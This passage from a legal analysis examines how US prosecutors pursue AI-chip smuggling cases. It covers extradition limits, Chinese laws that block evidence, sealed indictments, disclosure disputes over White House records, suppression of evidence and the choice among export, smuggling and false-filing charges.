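The United States can try an extradited person only for the offenses for which the other country surrendered him, under the rule of specialty, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Rauscher* (1886). If Thailand extradites a broker for fraud alone, prosecutors cannot add an ECRA count later unless Thailand agrees. Losing that count may matter little, since wire fraud carries the same 20-year maximum sentence, but prosecutors would have to prove the fraud.

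| Place | Extradition arrangement with the United States | What a prosecutor in a chip case can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | None | Refusal, if the defendant is Chinese |
| Hong Kong | Agreement suspended since August 2020 | No working channel |
| Taiwan | None | Local prosecution at best, if the defendant is Taiwanese |
| Singapore | Treaty of 1931, which Britain signed | Close attention to dual criminality |
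| Malaysia | Treaty in force since 1997 | A better chance for shipments after July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring a permit |
| Thailand | Treaty in force since 1991 | A better chance with fraud than with an export charge |
| Indonesia | None | A decision by the government, as in Lim's case |
| United Arab Emirates | None | A decision by the government |

Taiwan matters most at the moment because one of the three Super Micro defendants is Taiwanese and at large. Its 2002 agreement with the United States covers evidence but not extradition, and its extradition law generally bars surrendering Taiwanese nationals.

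Taiwan's prosecutors can still charge suspects at home. In May 2026, Taiwanese authorities arrested three suspects and seized 50 servers, according to a company statement (Supermicro 2026). That August, prosecutors in Keelung charged an Nvidia manager named Chang, who is not the Supermicro defendant Steven Chang.

### Chinese laws against giving evidence

Even when the defendant is in an American jail, some of the best evidence may be in China. Under the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018, nobody in China may give evidence or other help in a foreign criminal case without the Chinese authorities' approval. A buyer's accountant, for example, would need permission to tell the FBI what the chips cost and when they arrived. The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, applies the same rule to data stored in China that a foreign court or law enforcement agency requests. In serious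 cases, a company that breaks it can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban.

China can approve US requests for legal assistance under an agreement the two countries have had since 2001. But it objects to the chip controls, so its officials have little reason to help enforce them.

An American judge can still order a company to produce its records despite these laws, but has to consider the other country's interests. The Supreme Court established this in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), a civil case about a similar French law. A Chinese cloud company with an office in California may then have to choose between a contempt fine in the United States and a penalty in China. A trading company in Shenzhen with nothing in the United States can ignore the order.

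The defense can also have trouble getting evidence from China. A reseller may say that his Shenzhen customer lied to him, and the customer's emails might prove it, but the customer can cite Chinese law and refuse to provide them. American lawyers cannot easily question witnesses in China either, because China does not allow depositions there without official permission. The US State Department warns that people who take part in an unauthorized one could be detained. A willing witness can give a deposition in another country if the Chinese authorities let him leave.

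### Arrest outside China

People who trade in chips often travel, for example to meet suppliers or visit children at American universities. If the court keeps an indictment sealed, agents can wait and arrest the defendant when he lands in the United States. This is the simplest way to take him into custody, since no foreign government has to agree.

American prosecutors can ask a third country to arrest a defendant. In urgent cases, most extradition treaties allow police to hold a suspect before the full extradition papers arrive, and the requesting country then has a fixed period, often 60 days, to send them. Interpol can circulate a red notice, which asks police around the world to find someone, but each country decides whether a notice is enough to justify an arrest. A government may also deport a foreigner instead of extraditing him, and American courts will usually try a defendant regardless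 of how he was brought before them.

Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in April 2018, when he came to meet an engineer from an American aircraft engine maker. Xu believed he had recruited the engineer, who was cooperating with the FBI. Belgium extradited Xu six months later, and in 2022 a judge in Ohio sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors call this tactic a lure. They must consult the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before arranging one, because some countries consider lures a violation of their sovereignty and may refuse to extradite the person.

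Many of the chips in American indictments passed through Malaysia, which has extradited at least one person to the United States in a sanctions case. In March 2021 it sent Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to face money laundering charges connected with luxury goods for North Korea. North Korea responded by breaking off diplomatic relations with Malaysia. China buys far more from Malaysia than North Korea ever did, so Malaysia would find it much harder to extradite a Chinese executive.

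### Money, goods and export privileges

A defendant in Shenzhen may have property in the United States, such as a deposit with a server maker or crates in a California warehouse. The government can bring a civil forfeiture case against that property, and it normally has to show only that the property was more likely than not connected to a crime. Rule 43, which requires a criminal defendant to be present at trial, doesn't apply because the case is civil. If the owner stays abroad to avoid the criminal charge and sends a lawyer to claim the property, the judge can refuse to hear the claim.

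Payments often pass through a foreign bank's American account. In some circumstances, the US government can seize an equal sum from that account even though the defendant's money is in Hong Kong. The bank then has to recover its loss from its customer, so foreign banks and their governments dislike this power.

BIS can restrict a buyer's future purchases without a court order. It can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests. To prevent an imminent violation, it can also issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a person or company off from American exports for 180 days at a time. Both standards are far easier to meet than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But a listed buyer can have a relative register a new company, and BIS may need months to link it to the buyer.

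### Secret or public charges

A sealed indictment works only if the defendant doesn't know about it, so that he keeps traveling and has no new reason to wipe his phone or move his money. Agents can also keep watching the people around him. The indictment stops the limitations period from running while it is sealed, provided that prosecutors had a good reason for keeping it secret.

While an indictment is sealed, however, the smuggling may continue. A server maker that doesn't know its customer has been indicted may fill another order, and the government would be allowing exports it believes harm national security. A long wait can also endanger the charge. In *Doggett v. United States* (1992), the police arrested a man on drug charges eight and a half years after his indictment. He had lived openly in Virginia for the last six years and said he had not known about the charges. The Supreme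 Court threw out the case because the government had been negligent in looking for him. Prosecutors who seal an indictment should therefore keep a record of their attempts to find the defendant.

Publishing the charges makes it harder for the defendant to do business, because suppliers, banks and freight forwarders can refuse to deal with him. It may also prompt former employees to come forward. But it warns him to stay out of the United States and any other country that might arrest him. A buyer who works entirely inside China may lose little beyond the freedom to travel, and the shipments that a public indictment prevents are hard to count.

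Prosecutors have good reason to seal an indictment when the suspect travels often and agents can watch him. If he never leaves China, secrecy gains them very little, and they might as well make the charges public. They can also charge the participants separately and keep some of the charges sealed after they announce others, so a count of public cases would miss the sealed ones.

### The three Super Micro defendants

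The Manhattan prosecutors kept their March 2026 indictment secret for two days, just long enough to arrest two defendants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Wally Liaw, a US citizen living in California, and Willy Sun, a citizen of Taiwan, were to appear in court in Northern California. If Sun had heard about the charges before his arrest, he could have flown home, and Taiwan would probably not have sent him back.

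Prosecutors could have charged Steven Chang separately and kept his name out of the public indictment, but it would have done little good. Anyone at Super Micro's Taiwan office who read about the arrests would have wondered about the people who worked with Liaw, and Chang would have known to stay away.

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first. The judge released Liaw on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleads not guilty to Nvidia smuggling charges*.

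MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that Sun changed his plea on October 8, 2026, and that the change became public the next day in newly unsealed court documents. He admitted four conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The obstruction charge, which was not among the three counts in the March indictment, probably reflects the dummy servers and Sun's lies to a Commerce Department officer.

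Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives Sun's sentencing date as September 8, 2027, and notes that the terms of any cooperation were still undisclosed in October. EconoTimes later reported that Sun is required to testify. It dates his plea agreement to November, but he had entered the plea in court a month earlier.

Reports differ on when Liaw will stand trial. The judge first scheduled the trial for November 2, 2026. According to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, he moved it to March 2027 at a hearing on June 10, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro and said the company's response might help the defense. In August, Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, still gave March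 as the trial date. EconoTimes later wrote that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. The judge may have postponed the trial again, or May 3 may be the date of another hearing. March 2027 is better supported because it can be traced to a particular hearing. The docket, case 26-cr-100 in the Southern District of New York, would show any later change.

Chang had still not appeared in court by October 10, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors can try Liaw without him, but Liaw's lawyers may tell the jury that Chang ran the scheme. If Chang comes to New York after Liaw's trial, prosecutors will have to present their evidence again. They would need Sun to testify a second time, because they could not normally use his earlier testimony against Chang, who would have had no chance to cross-examine him.

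Chang may also be able to challenge the indictment without leaving Taiwan. The government calls him a fugitive, and judges often refuse to hear motions from fugitives. But in *United States v. Bescond* (2021), the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the Manhattan court, held that a French banker who had stayed at home in France after her indictment was not a fugitive. Chang could rely on that decision if he was already living in Taiwan when the grand jury charged him.

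### Meng Wanzhou's arrest in Canada

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport on December 1, 2018, while she was changing planes. She was the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the daughter of its founder. American prosecutors had secretly obtained a warrant that August, accusing her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran.

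Meng's lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions on Iran, which Canada did not share, so it failed the dual criminality test. In May 2020 Heather Holmes, a judge in British Columbia, ruled against them. She treated the alleged lie to the bank as fraud and held that she could consider the American sanctions to understand why the lie put the bank at risk. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a smuggler who lied to Dell about where its servers were going.

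But the ruling did not get Meng to New York. She spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver while her lawyers raised other objections. One was that the extradition was an abuse of process because President Trump had said he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal with China. In September 2021, before the judge had decided whether to commit her for extradition, Meng and the Justice Department agreed to defer the prosecution. She accepted a statement of facts about what she had told the bank, pleaded not guilty and flew home. The government later dropped the charges.

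Canada suffered consequences for arresting Meng in an American case. Nine days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and held them for more than 1,000 days. In 2019 it also blocked much of Canada's trade in canola seed. Beijing denied that it had detained the men in retaliation, but it released them as Meng left Canada.

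China is the largest trading partner of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and their governments will remember what happened to Canada. They may worry less about extraditing a smuggler little known in Beijing. Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, without suffering comparable retaliation. The risk of retaliation is greatest when the defendant is a senior executive of a large Chinese technology company, who is also the person prosecutors would most like to question about who ordered the chips.

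### Chinese companies as defendants

Prosecutors can try a foreign company without extraditing any of its executives, because Rule 43 allows an organization to appear through a lawyer. They must first serve the company with a summons, which can take a long time, as it did with Pangang Group, a state-owned Chinese metals company.

In 2012 the Justice Department accused Pangang and three subsidiaries of economic espionage over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The rules then required prosecutors to send a copy of the summons to a US address, and Pangang had none. Prosecutors delivered summonses to an American affiliate, but the court repeatedly threw them out, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Partly because of this, the rule changed in 2016 to let prosecutors serve a foreign company by any method that gives it notice.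 In 2018 the Ninth Circuit declined to overturn a ruling that serving Pangang's American lawyers was enough.

Pangang then claimed immunity as part of the Chinese state. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim under the federal immunity statute in 2021 and under common law in 2025, holding that state ownership and control are not enough by themselves. The trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later, the Justice Department dropped the case with prejudice, which means it can never bring those charges again.

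The rulings will help prosecutors in chip cases. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where prosecutors brought the ALX and Earthmade cases, and a state-owned data center operator charged there would find it hard to avoid service or claim immunity on the same grounds. The dismissal is harder to interpret because the government gave no reason. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving decades-old cross-border conduct. If that was the reason, prosecutors could have similar trouble in a chip case after a long delay. But the charge was economic espionage, so they may instead have had the same trouble as in the Ding case, which would not arise in a chip case. The public record also does not show whether relations with China played any part.

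Huawei's trial in Brooklyn began in September 2026. On November 24, the jury convicted Huawei and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts but acquitted them of racketeering conspiracy and obstruction of justice (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The convictions therefore include the sanctions charges, which, like charges under ECRA, require proof that the defendant acted willfully. Prosecutors had narrowed the case in April to "streamlined charges" (Bishop, 2026, *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*).

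Huawei says it will appeal, and a court in Washington state has delayed another Huawei trial, over T-Mobile's trade secrets, until 2027 (Weld, 2025, *Huawei Trial In Wash. Again Delayed, Till 2027*).

The verdict against Huawei should encourage prosecutors who want to charge a large Chinese buyer of smuggled chips, because it shows that an American jury can convict such a company even if its executives stay in China. But the evidence in Brooklyn was about banks, Iran and stolen technology, so the jury did not have to decide where any chips went. The case also took almost eight years, and the verdict will send nobody to prison, although Huawei may have to pay billions of dollars.

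Huawei had good reasons to defend itself because it sells equipment around the world and deals with international banks, and it could afford years of legal fees. A front company in Shenzhen with three employees and no property abroad can ignore a summons. A judge could fine it for contempt, but the government would have no obvious way to collect the fine, and the owner could close the company and open another.

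## Keeping the case intact between indictment and verdict

Agents arrested Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in the United States in late 2025, so prosecutors in Houston did not have to extradite them. But six months later, their case was at risk because the judge had ordered the Justice Department to give the defense private White House communications about chip sales to China, and had indicated that a refusal would warrant dismissal.

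A case can weaken after indictment for ordinary reasons, such as a judge excluding the phone that held the most incriminating messages. A chip case can also weaken if the government changes its policy on the chips the defendant is accused of smuggling.

### What prosecutors must disclose

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defense any evidence that favors the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) applies the same duty to evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility. Before Willy Sun testifies against Wally Liaw in Manhattan, for example, prosecutors must tell Liaw's lawyers what Sun hopes to gain by testifying. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets defendants inspect government-held documents that are material to preparing their defense.

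In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must find out about evidence favorable to the defendant that is known to others acting for the government in the case, such as the police. In a chip case, this group, which lawyers call the prosecution team, can include BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and several FBI offices. If a BIS official who worked on the case had emailed a colleague that exporters could not understand the chip rules, a defendant who says he thought his sale was legal would want that email. If it surfaced only after the trial, he could ask a court to overturn his conviction.

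The prosecution team normally doesn't have a private company's records until the company hands them over. When Super Micro answers the grand jury subpoena that delayed Liaw's trial, the company's records will be in the government's possession, and Liaw can ask for the ones that matter to his defense.

### The White House records in the Houston case

The Justice Department announced the charges against Gong and Yuan on December 8, 2025, along with Alan Hao Hsu's guilty plea. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, as saying that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology." The department also said that exporting the chips to China was "strictly prohibited."

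Hours later, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he would let Nvidia ship H200s to vetted customers in China, as Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) recounts. The government was to receive 25% of the revenue. The Houston case concerns H100s and H200s, and The Wire China reports that many of the chips were H200s, the model Trump had just agreed to allow. Prosecutors had also overstated the law, because BIS could have licensed the sales, although it would almost certainly have refused.

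Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty. Lawyers for one of them asked for more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China, arguing that it might prove their client's innocence. They also argued that Trump controlled the Justice Department so tightly that prosecutors' duty to disclose covered his actions.

In early June 2026, Senior Judge Kenneth Hoyt went beyond the defense's request and told prosecutors to examine "any and all statements published or unpublished" for any presidential policy that affected enforcement of the laws in the case, even "tangentially." He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together make up the branch of government that prosecutes. The department asked him to reconsider, saying the communications were privileged.

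The trial was due to start on Monday, June 15. Hoyt postponed it without setting a new date, and late that day he also withdrew his demand for the White House communications. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that the withdrawal was in one paragraph at the end of the order delaying the trial. He found that prosecutors had met their obligations without producing the communications.

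News coverage since then mentions no new trial date, verdict or dismissal. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes still described the Houston charges as allegations, which is consistent with a case awaiting trial. The docket in the Southern District of Texas would show the case's current status.

Hoyt's first order would have been hard to defend on appeal. Courts usually limit the prosecution team to people who worked on the case, and nothing public suggests that the White House helped to investigate Gong or Yuan. The order was also very broad, calling for a search of everything the president had said on the subject. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a president's general claim of privilege must give way to a demonstrated, specific need for evidence in a criminal trial, but the prosecutor in that case had asked for recordings of particular conversations.

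Another defendant might do better with a narrower request, such as for any instruction the White House gave BIS about H200 licenses before the arrests. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that she was not entirely surprised by the ruling, because the administration has directed the department so publicly. If a jury convicts Gong or Yuan, he can also argue on appeal that Hoyt's first ruling was correct.

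### Whether the H200 policy excuses earlier exports

Prosecutors answer that no license covered the chips at the time of the alleged scheme, and the dates support them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong covers conduct from November 1, 2023 to December 2, 2025, the day an agent signed it. Trump announced the new policy six days later.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar sequence of events in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Prosecutors accused the company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an American arms embargo. The president had lifted the embargo before the indictment, but the Court held that the government could still prosecute violations committed while it was in force. Congress has enacted a similar rule for repealed statutes, which keeps people liable for earlier violations unless the repeal expressly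 says otherwise.

Gong and Yuan have a weaker argument than Curtiss-Wright did, because exporting H200s to China still requires a license. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, also distinguished the alleged violations from the later policy change when she spoke to CyberScoop.

It is therefore unclear how private White House papers could prove anyone innocent. Even if they showed that officials had decided in the summer of 2025 to allow H200 sales, an unannounced decision is not a license, and Gong and Yuan did not know about it, so it could not have affected what they believed. Courts protect people who relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal, as the Supreme Court did in *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), but that defense requires the defendant to have heard the assurance.

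Public statements are more useful to the defense because they can affect whether a defendant acted willfully. In August 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, in China in return for 15% of the revenue. A trader might say he took this to mean that the restrictions were ending. To make that argument, he would need only proof that he had read the news, not the government's files. The argument would not help him with anything he shipped before August, and he would still have to explain the false paperwork if prosecutors could show that he knew about it.

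The defense could also claim selective prosecution, arguing that the government is punishing small traders for sales it now lets Nvidia make. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) makes this very difficult. A defendant must show that prosecutors spared others in the same position and singled him out for a forbidden reason, such as his race. He must produce some evidence of both even to obtain government documents on the subject. Nvidia is not in the same position as an alleged smuggler if it sells under a license. A better comparison would be people who shipped chips without a license and whom prosecutors knowingly left alone, but a defendant has few ways of finding them.

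### How the policy could affect a jury

Jurors may care less about the dates. If a prosecutor tells them that H200s in China endanger the country, they are likely to wonder why the president is willing to sell H200s to China for a share of the money. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls." If one juror refuses to convict, the judge will probably have to declare a mistrial. If all twelve acquit, the government cannot appeal, even if the jurors ignored the law.

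Prosecutors can ask the judge to keep the later policy out of the trial, because it is irrelevant to what the law required in 2024 or 2025 and might mislead the jury. If the judge agrees, the defense can't argue about the policy, but some jurors will have seen the news. It would also help to say as little as possible about national security in the opening statement, because a change in policy would do less damage to a case about people who lied to get around a license requirement than to one about national security. ECRA does not require proof that an export did any harm.

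Cannon suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer, who could explain that the president's comments did not change the policy in force at the time. Prosecutors may need such a witness anyway to prove that there was no license. In *United States v. Martinez-Rios* (2010), an immigration case, the Fifth Circuit held that a certificate that the government has no record of a permission is testimony, so the defendant has a right to question a witness about it. That ruling binds the court in Houston.

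The officer could tell the jury that an exporter needed a license on the dates in the indictment, that BIS has no application from these defendants, and that a Truth Social post does not take the place of a license. She could add that the January 2026 policy helps only exporters who apply, and that someone who ships an H200 under a false label has not applied.

But the defense would then cross-examine her, and she would probably have to agree that BIS might now approve a sale of the same chip to a Chinese company. If she testified about what the policy "really" was in late 2025, the defense could ask what she knew about discussions at the White House, and could then renew its request for the records. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to limit her testimony to the published rules and the license files.

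The H200 argument could come up in most of the other cases, because the January policy also covers less powerful chips such as the A100 and H100. The argument is weaker where the servers contained newer models. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Manhattan case involves both H200s and B200s. Prosecutors there can build their case around the B200s, which the January policy does not cover. If the defense suggests that the government no longer cares about smuggling, prosecutors can also point out that BIS tightened its rules on Southeast Asia in November 2026.

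### Suppressed evidence

In the ALX Solutions case, the messages that the U.S. Department of Justice calls incriminating came from phones that agents seized while searching the company's office. If a judge ruled the search illegal, prosecutors would probably be unable to use those messages or any evidence they found only because of them.

Agents normally need a warrant to search a phone. The defense may argue that the warrant was too broad or that the agent's affidavit contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood. However, under *United States v. Leon* (1984), judges usually admit the evidence if agents reasonably relied on a warrant later found defective.

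The rules are looser at the border, where agents held Matthew Kelly's phone, but courts disagree about how much looser. In *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018), which involved a man caught at an airport with gun parts bound for Turkey, the Fourth Circuit held that agents need some specific suspicion of a phone's owner before a forensic search, in which technicians copy and analyze the phone's contents. The Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Touset* (2018) that they need none. Kelly's case is in Georgia, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, so he would struggle to suppress evidence from the phone even if agents never got a warrant.

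If Kelly succeeded, prosecutors could probably still use his group chat against Stanley Zheng and Tommy English. A defendant can suppress evidence only if the search violated his own rights, and *Alderman v. United States* (1969) makes no exception for alleged co-conspirators. The judge would then have to tell the jury to ignore the messages when deciding Kelly's guilt, or try him separately. Agents can also guard against losing such evidence by getting the same conversation from another participant's phone.

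Statements a suspect makes during a search may be harder to keep in evidence. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was a trade secret case, but chip investigators carry out similar searches. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*, 18 police officers and FBI agents knocked on Ding's door at about six o'clock on a Saturday morning. The judge suppressed his statements because agents had violated *Miranda*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. The judge still let prosecutors use the contents of Ding's devices because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily.

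The jury convicted Ding on every count without the statements, and the judge's later acquittal on the espionage counts was unrelated to the search. Losing such statements could hurt a chip case more, because prosecutors may need a suspect's lies to prove what he knew. If agents forget to give the Miranda warning, prosecutors cannot use his false explanation of where the servers went to prove their case. They can generally still use it to contradict him if he testifies differently, as long as he spoke voluntarily.

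The government can appeal a suppression order before trial if it certifies that the evidence is substantial proof of an important fact, but the appeal can take a year or more. A defendant who loses the same argument normally can't appeal until after a conviction.

### Classified evidence

Some of what the government knows about chip smuggling may come from informants or intercepted calls that it wants to keep secret. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs the use of such material in criminal cases. Prosecutors can first ask the judge, without the defense present, for permission to remove classified details from what they disclose or to provide a summary instead. A defendant who wants to use classified information at trial must give notice, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether it is relevant and admissible. If it is, prosecutors can offer a substitute, such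 as a written admission of the fact it would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself as the original would. Otherwise, prosecutors can disclose the information, which may expose its source, or the attorney general can formally object. If the attorney general objects, the judge normally dismisses the indictment but can choose a milder remedy, such as dropping one count or barring a witness.

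Suppose an informant inside a Shenzhen company reported that a California reseller did not seem to know where his servers were going. The report favors the reseller, so prosecutors cannot simply leave it in a classified file. They might offer to admit that someone with access to the company's records had said this. If the defense could show that it needed to question the informant, prosecutors might have to drop the charges that depend on the reseller's knowledge. Before the indictment, prosecutors should therefore ask the intelligence agencies what material they hold, while there is still time to choose charges that can be proved without that material.

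The same procedures would have applied to any classified papers among the White House records in Houston. They do not cover a claim of executive privilege over unclassified records, which is one reason the Houston dispute had no ready-made compromise.

### Delay

The Speedy Trial Act requires a federal trial to start within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance in that court, whichever is later. Chip cases can lawfully take much longer, because the clock stops while a motion or a government appeal is pending. The judge can also stop it for up to a year while the parties wait for evidence from abroad, or grant a postponement after explaining why justice requires it, for instance because the lawyers have thousands of Chinese messages to translate.

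Delay often hurts the prosecution more than the defense, because the prosecution has to prove the case. A warehouse worker may forget which crates he relabeled, or a foreign witness may go home. In a chip case, export policy can also change again before the jury hears the evidence. If the Houston trial had taken place in early December 2025, jurors would have heard about chips that the government was still refusing to let into China. But prosecutors sometimes gain from waiting. Sun pleaded guilty less than four weeks before Liaw's original trial date, and the postponement gives prosecutors time to check his account against the documents.

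The Sixth Amendment separately limits trial delays. Under *Barker v. Wingo* (1972), judges consider how long the delay lasted, who caused it, whether the defendant objected and whether it harmed his defense. Delaying on purpose to gain an advantage counts heavily against the government. A defendant who asked for the postponements will rarely win.

A judge who finds that a delay violated the Sixth Amendment right to a speedy trial must dismiss the charges permanently. If the delay violated only the Speedy Trial Act, the judge can dismiss the charges but let prosecutors file them again, and is more likely to do so if the crime is serious and the delay was an honest mistake. If the five-year statute of limitations has expired by then, prosecutors generally have six months to get a new indictment.

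## Choosing lesser counts and accepting pleas

Prosecutors can choose charges that they could still prove if a witness flew home or a judge excluded a phone from evidence. A crate of H100s shipped to Kuala Lumpur as "computer parts" may support half a dozen federal charges, some of which do not depend on whether the crate was going on to China.

### What each count requires

| Charge | State of mind | Must prosecutors prove the destination? | Maximum prison term |
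|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA violation | Knew the conduct was unlawful | Yes, if the need for a license depends on it | 20 years |
| Smuggling (18 U.S.C. 554) | Knew of the export and, as courts generally read the statute, that it was illegal | Not if it was illegal for another reason, such as a false export filing | 10 years |
| Conspiracy (18 U.S.C. 371) | Joined the agreement and intended its unlawful aim | Depends on what the defendants agreed to do | 5 years |
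| False statement to the government (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knew the statement was false and that making it was unlawful | Only that the declared destination was false, if that was the lie | 5 years |
| False export filing (13 U.S.C. 305) | Knew the information was false or misleading | The same | 5 years |
| Money laundering (18 U.S.C. 1956) | Knew the money came from crime, or moved it to promote a crime | Depends on the underlying crime | 20 years |

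Smuggling is the usual alternative to an ECRA charge. The smuggling statute says "knowingly" instead of "willfully," which helps prosecutors only a little if they still have to show that the defendant knew the export was illegal. It helps more that the statute covers exports "contrary to any law or regulation," because an export can be illegal either because the exporter had no license for China or because somebody lied about the goods in the export filing. In the Houston investigation, a New York shipping company filed records that listed the goods as "adapters" requiring no license and the destination as a freight facility near Toronto's airport. If the boxes held H200s, those filings were false even if the chips never left Canada.

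A charge of false export filing relies on the same lie and doesn't require proof that the export itself was illegal. Exporters must file for almost any shipment worth $2,500 or more, so there is nearly always a filing to check. But a freight forwarder often submits it, using whatever information the customer provided. Prosecutors then have to prove that the defendant knew the information was false and caused the forwarder to submit it.

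Prosecutors can bring a false statement charge without showing that anything was exported. But the lie must concern a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, so a false promise to a server maker may not be enough.

Prosecutors might instead charge the buyer with wire fraud, much as Singapore has done under its own law, but American courts have disagreed about whether lying to a seller about where goods are going is fraud. In *United States v. Schwartz* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the fraud convictions of buyers who had told this kind of lie to a manufacturer of night-vision goggles. A year later, in *United States v. Bruchhausen*, the Ninth Circuit reversed the fraud convictions of a man who had lied to American companies to buy equipment for the Soviet bloc. It reasoned that the sellers had received the full price and had no property right in the goods' destination. The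 Supreme Court helped prosecutors in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) by holding that fraud does not require an intent to cause the victim a financial loss. But that case was about a painting contract, and defendants in the Ninth Circuit would still cite *Bruchhausen*.

ECRA has its own conspiracy provision, with a 20-year maximum, so prosecutors can often charge the same agreement under either ECRA or Section 371. Section 371 also covers conspiracies to defraud the United States, which include using deceit to obstruct an agency's work. Staging an inspection for BIS could qualify regardless of where the real servers had gone. AsiaOne reported that Willy Sun admitted conspiracy to defraud the United States as one of his four counts.

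Money laundering carries as long a sentence as an ECRA violation, so it is not a lesser count. It is useful to prosecutors because one form of the crime is sending money into the United States to promote certain offenses, including smuggling, even if the money comes from a lawful business. A wire transfer from Hong Kong to pay for chips may therefore be a crime in itself. Prosecutors can prove the transfer with bank records, but they still have to show what the money was for.

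If prosecutors charge two crimes together, jurors who doubt one can still convict on the other. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors accuse Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English of conspiring both to smuggle and to violate export controls. But if both charges depend on the failure to get the same export license, a jury that doubts the chips were bound for China will probably reject both.

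### Hsu, Yuan and Gong

Prosecutors in Houston charged three men with different offenses. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to "smuggling and unlawful export activities," for which Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Benlin Yuan faced up to 20 years on a charge of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and Fanyue Gong faced up to 10 years on a charge of conspiring to smuggle.

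Hsu's second count was probably false export filing. KEDT (2025) calls it "unlawful export of information," and the complaints against the other two men use a similar heading for the false filing statute. The 10-year maximum also implies that he did not plead guilty to an ECRA count.

Hsu's lesser counts, which carried a lower maximum sentence, were more likely part of what he received for pleading guilty than a result of weak evidence about the chips' destination. This is an inference, since the government has not explained its choice. Prosecutors said that more than $50 million in wire transfers had come from China and that the chips had gone to China, Hong Kong and other destinations. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the scheme involved more than 7,000 H100s and H200s, and that Hsu told suppliers he was reselling them to customers in the United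 States, Malaysia and Thailand. In February 2025, BIS investigators seized a misdescribed shipment in Atlanta. Hsu would have had trouble persuading a jury that he thought all this was lawful.

The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint alleges that Yuan joined the conspiracy on or about May 21, 2025, after agents had removed chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The owners believed that an undercover agent had stolen the chips and agreed to pay him $1 million to return them. Yuan, who ran a Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, arranged for six people to inspect the chips first. When a man working for the buyers asked him on May 23 to make sure the inspectors did not reveal where the chips were going or mention "[our] end in China," Yuan replied, "Alright."

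This exchange may explain the heavier charge, because it mentions China and shows Yuan agreeing to hide something. But everyone in the chat thought they were dealing with a thief demanding a ransom, so his lawyers have a good argument that Yuan had reason not to reveal information about customers. "Our end in China" could also mean the colleagues who arranged the inspection rather than the chips' destination.

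The later evidence of what Yuan knew is stronger, but it dates from after BIS detained the goods on May 28. In June, a colleague shared a document with him about which company to name as the seller if Yuan's own company posed as the buyer. It described one possible seller as a shell company that could not withstand BIS scrutiny, and included the question of whether the planned story would violate the EAR. Yuan replied in a voice message that "manipulating this" would be "quite obvious." Prosecutors can say he was worried about getting caught. The defense can say he was arguing against the lie, and will also point out that he had earlier told colleagues to base their answer "on the facts."

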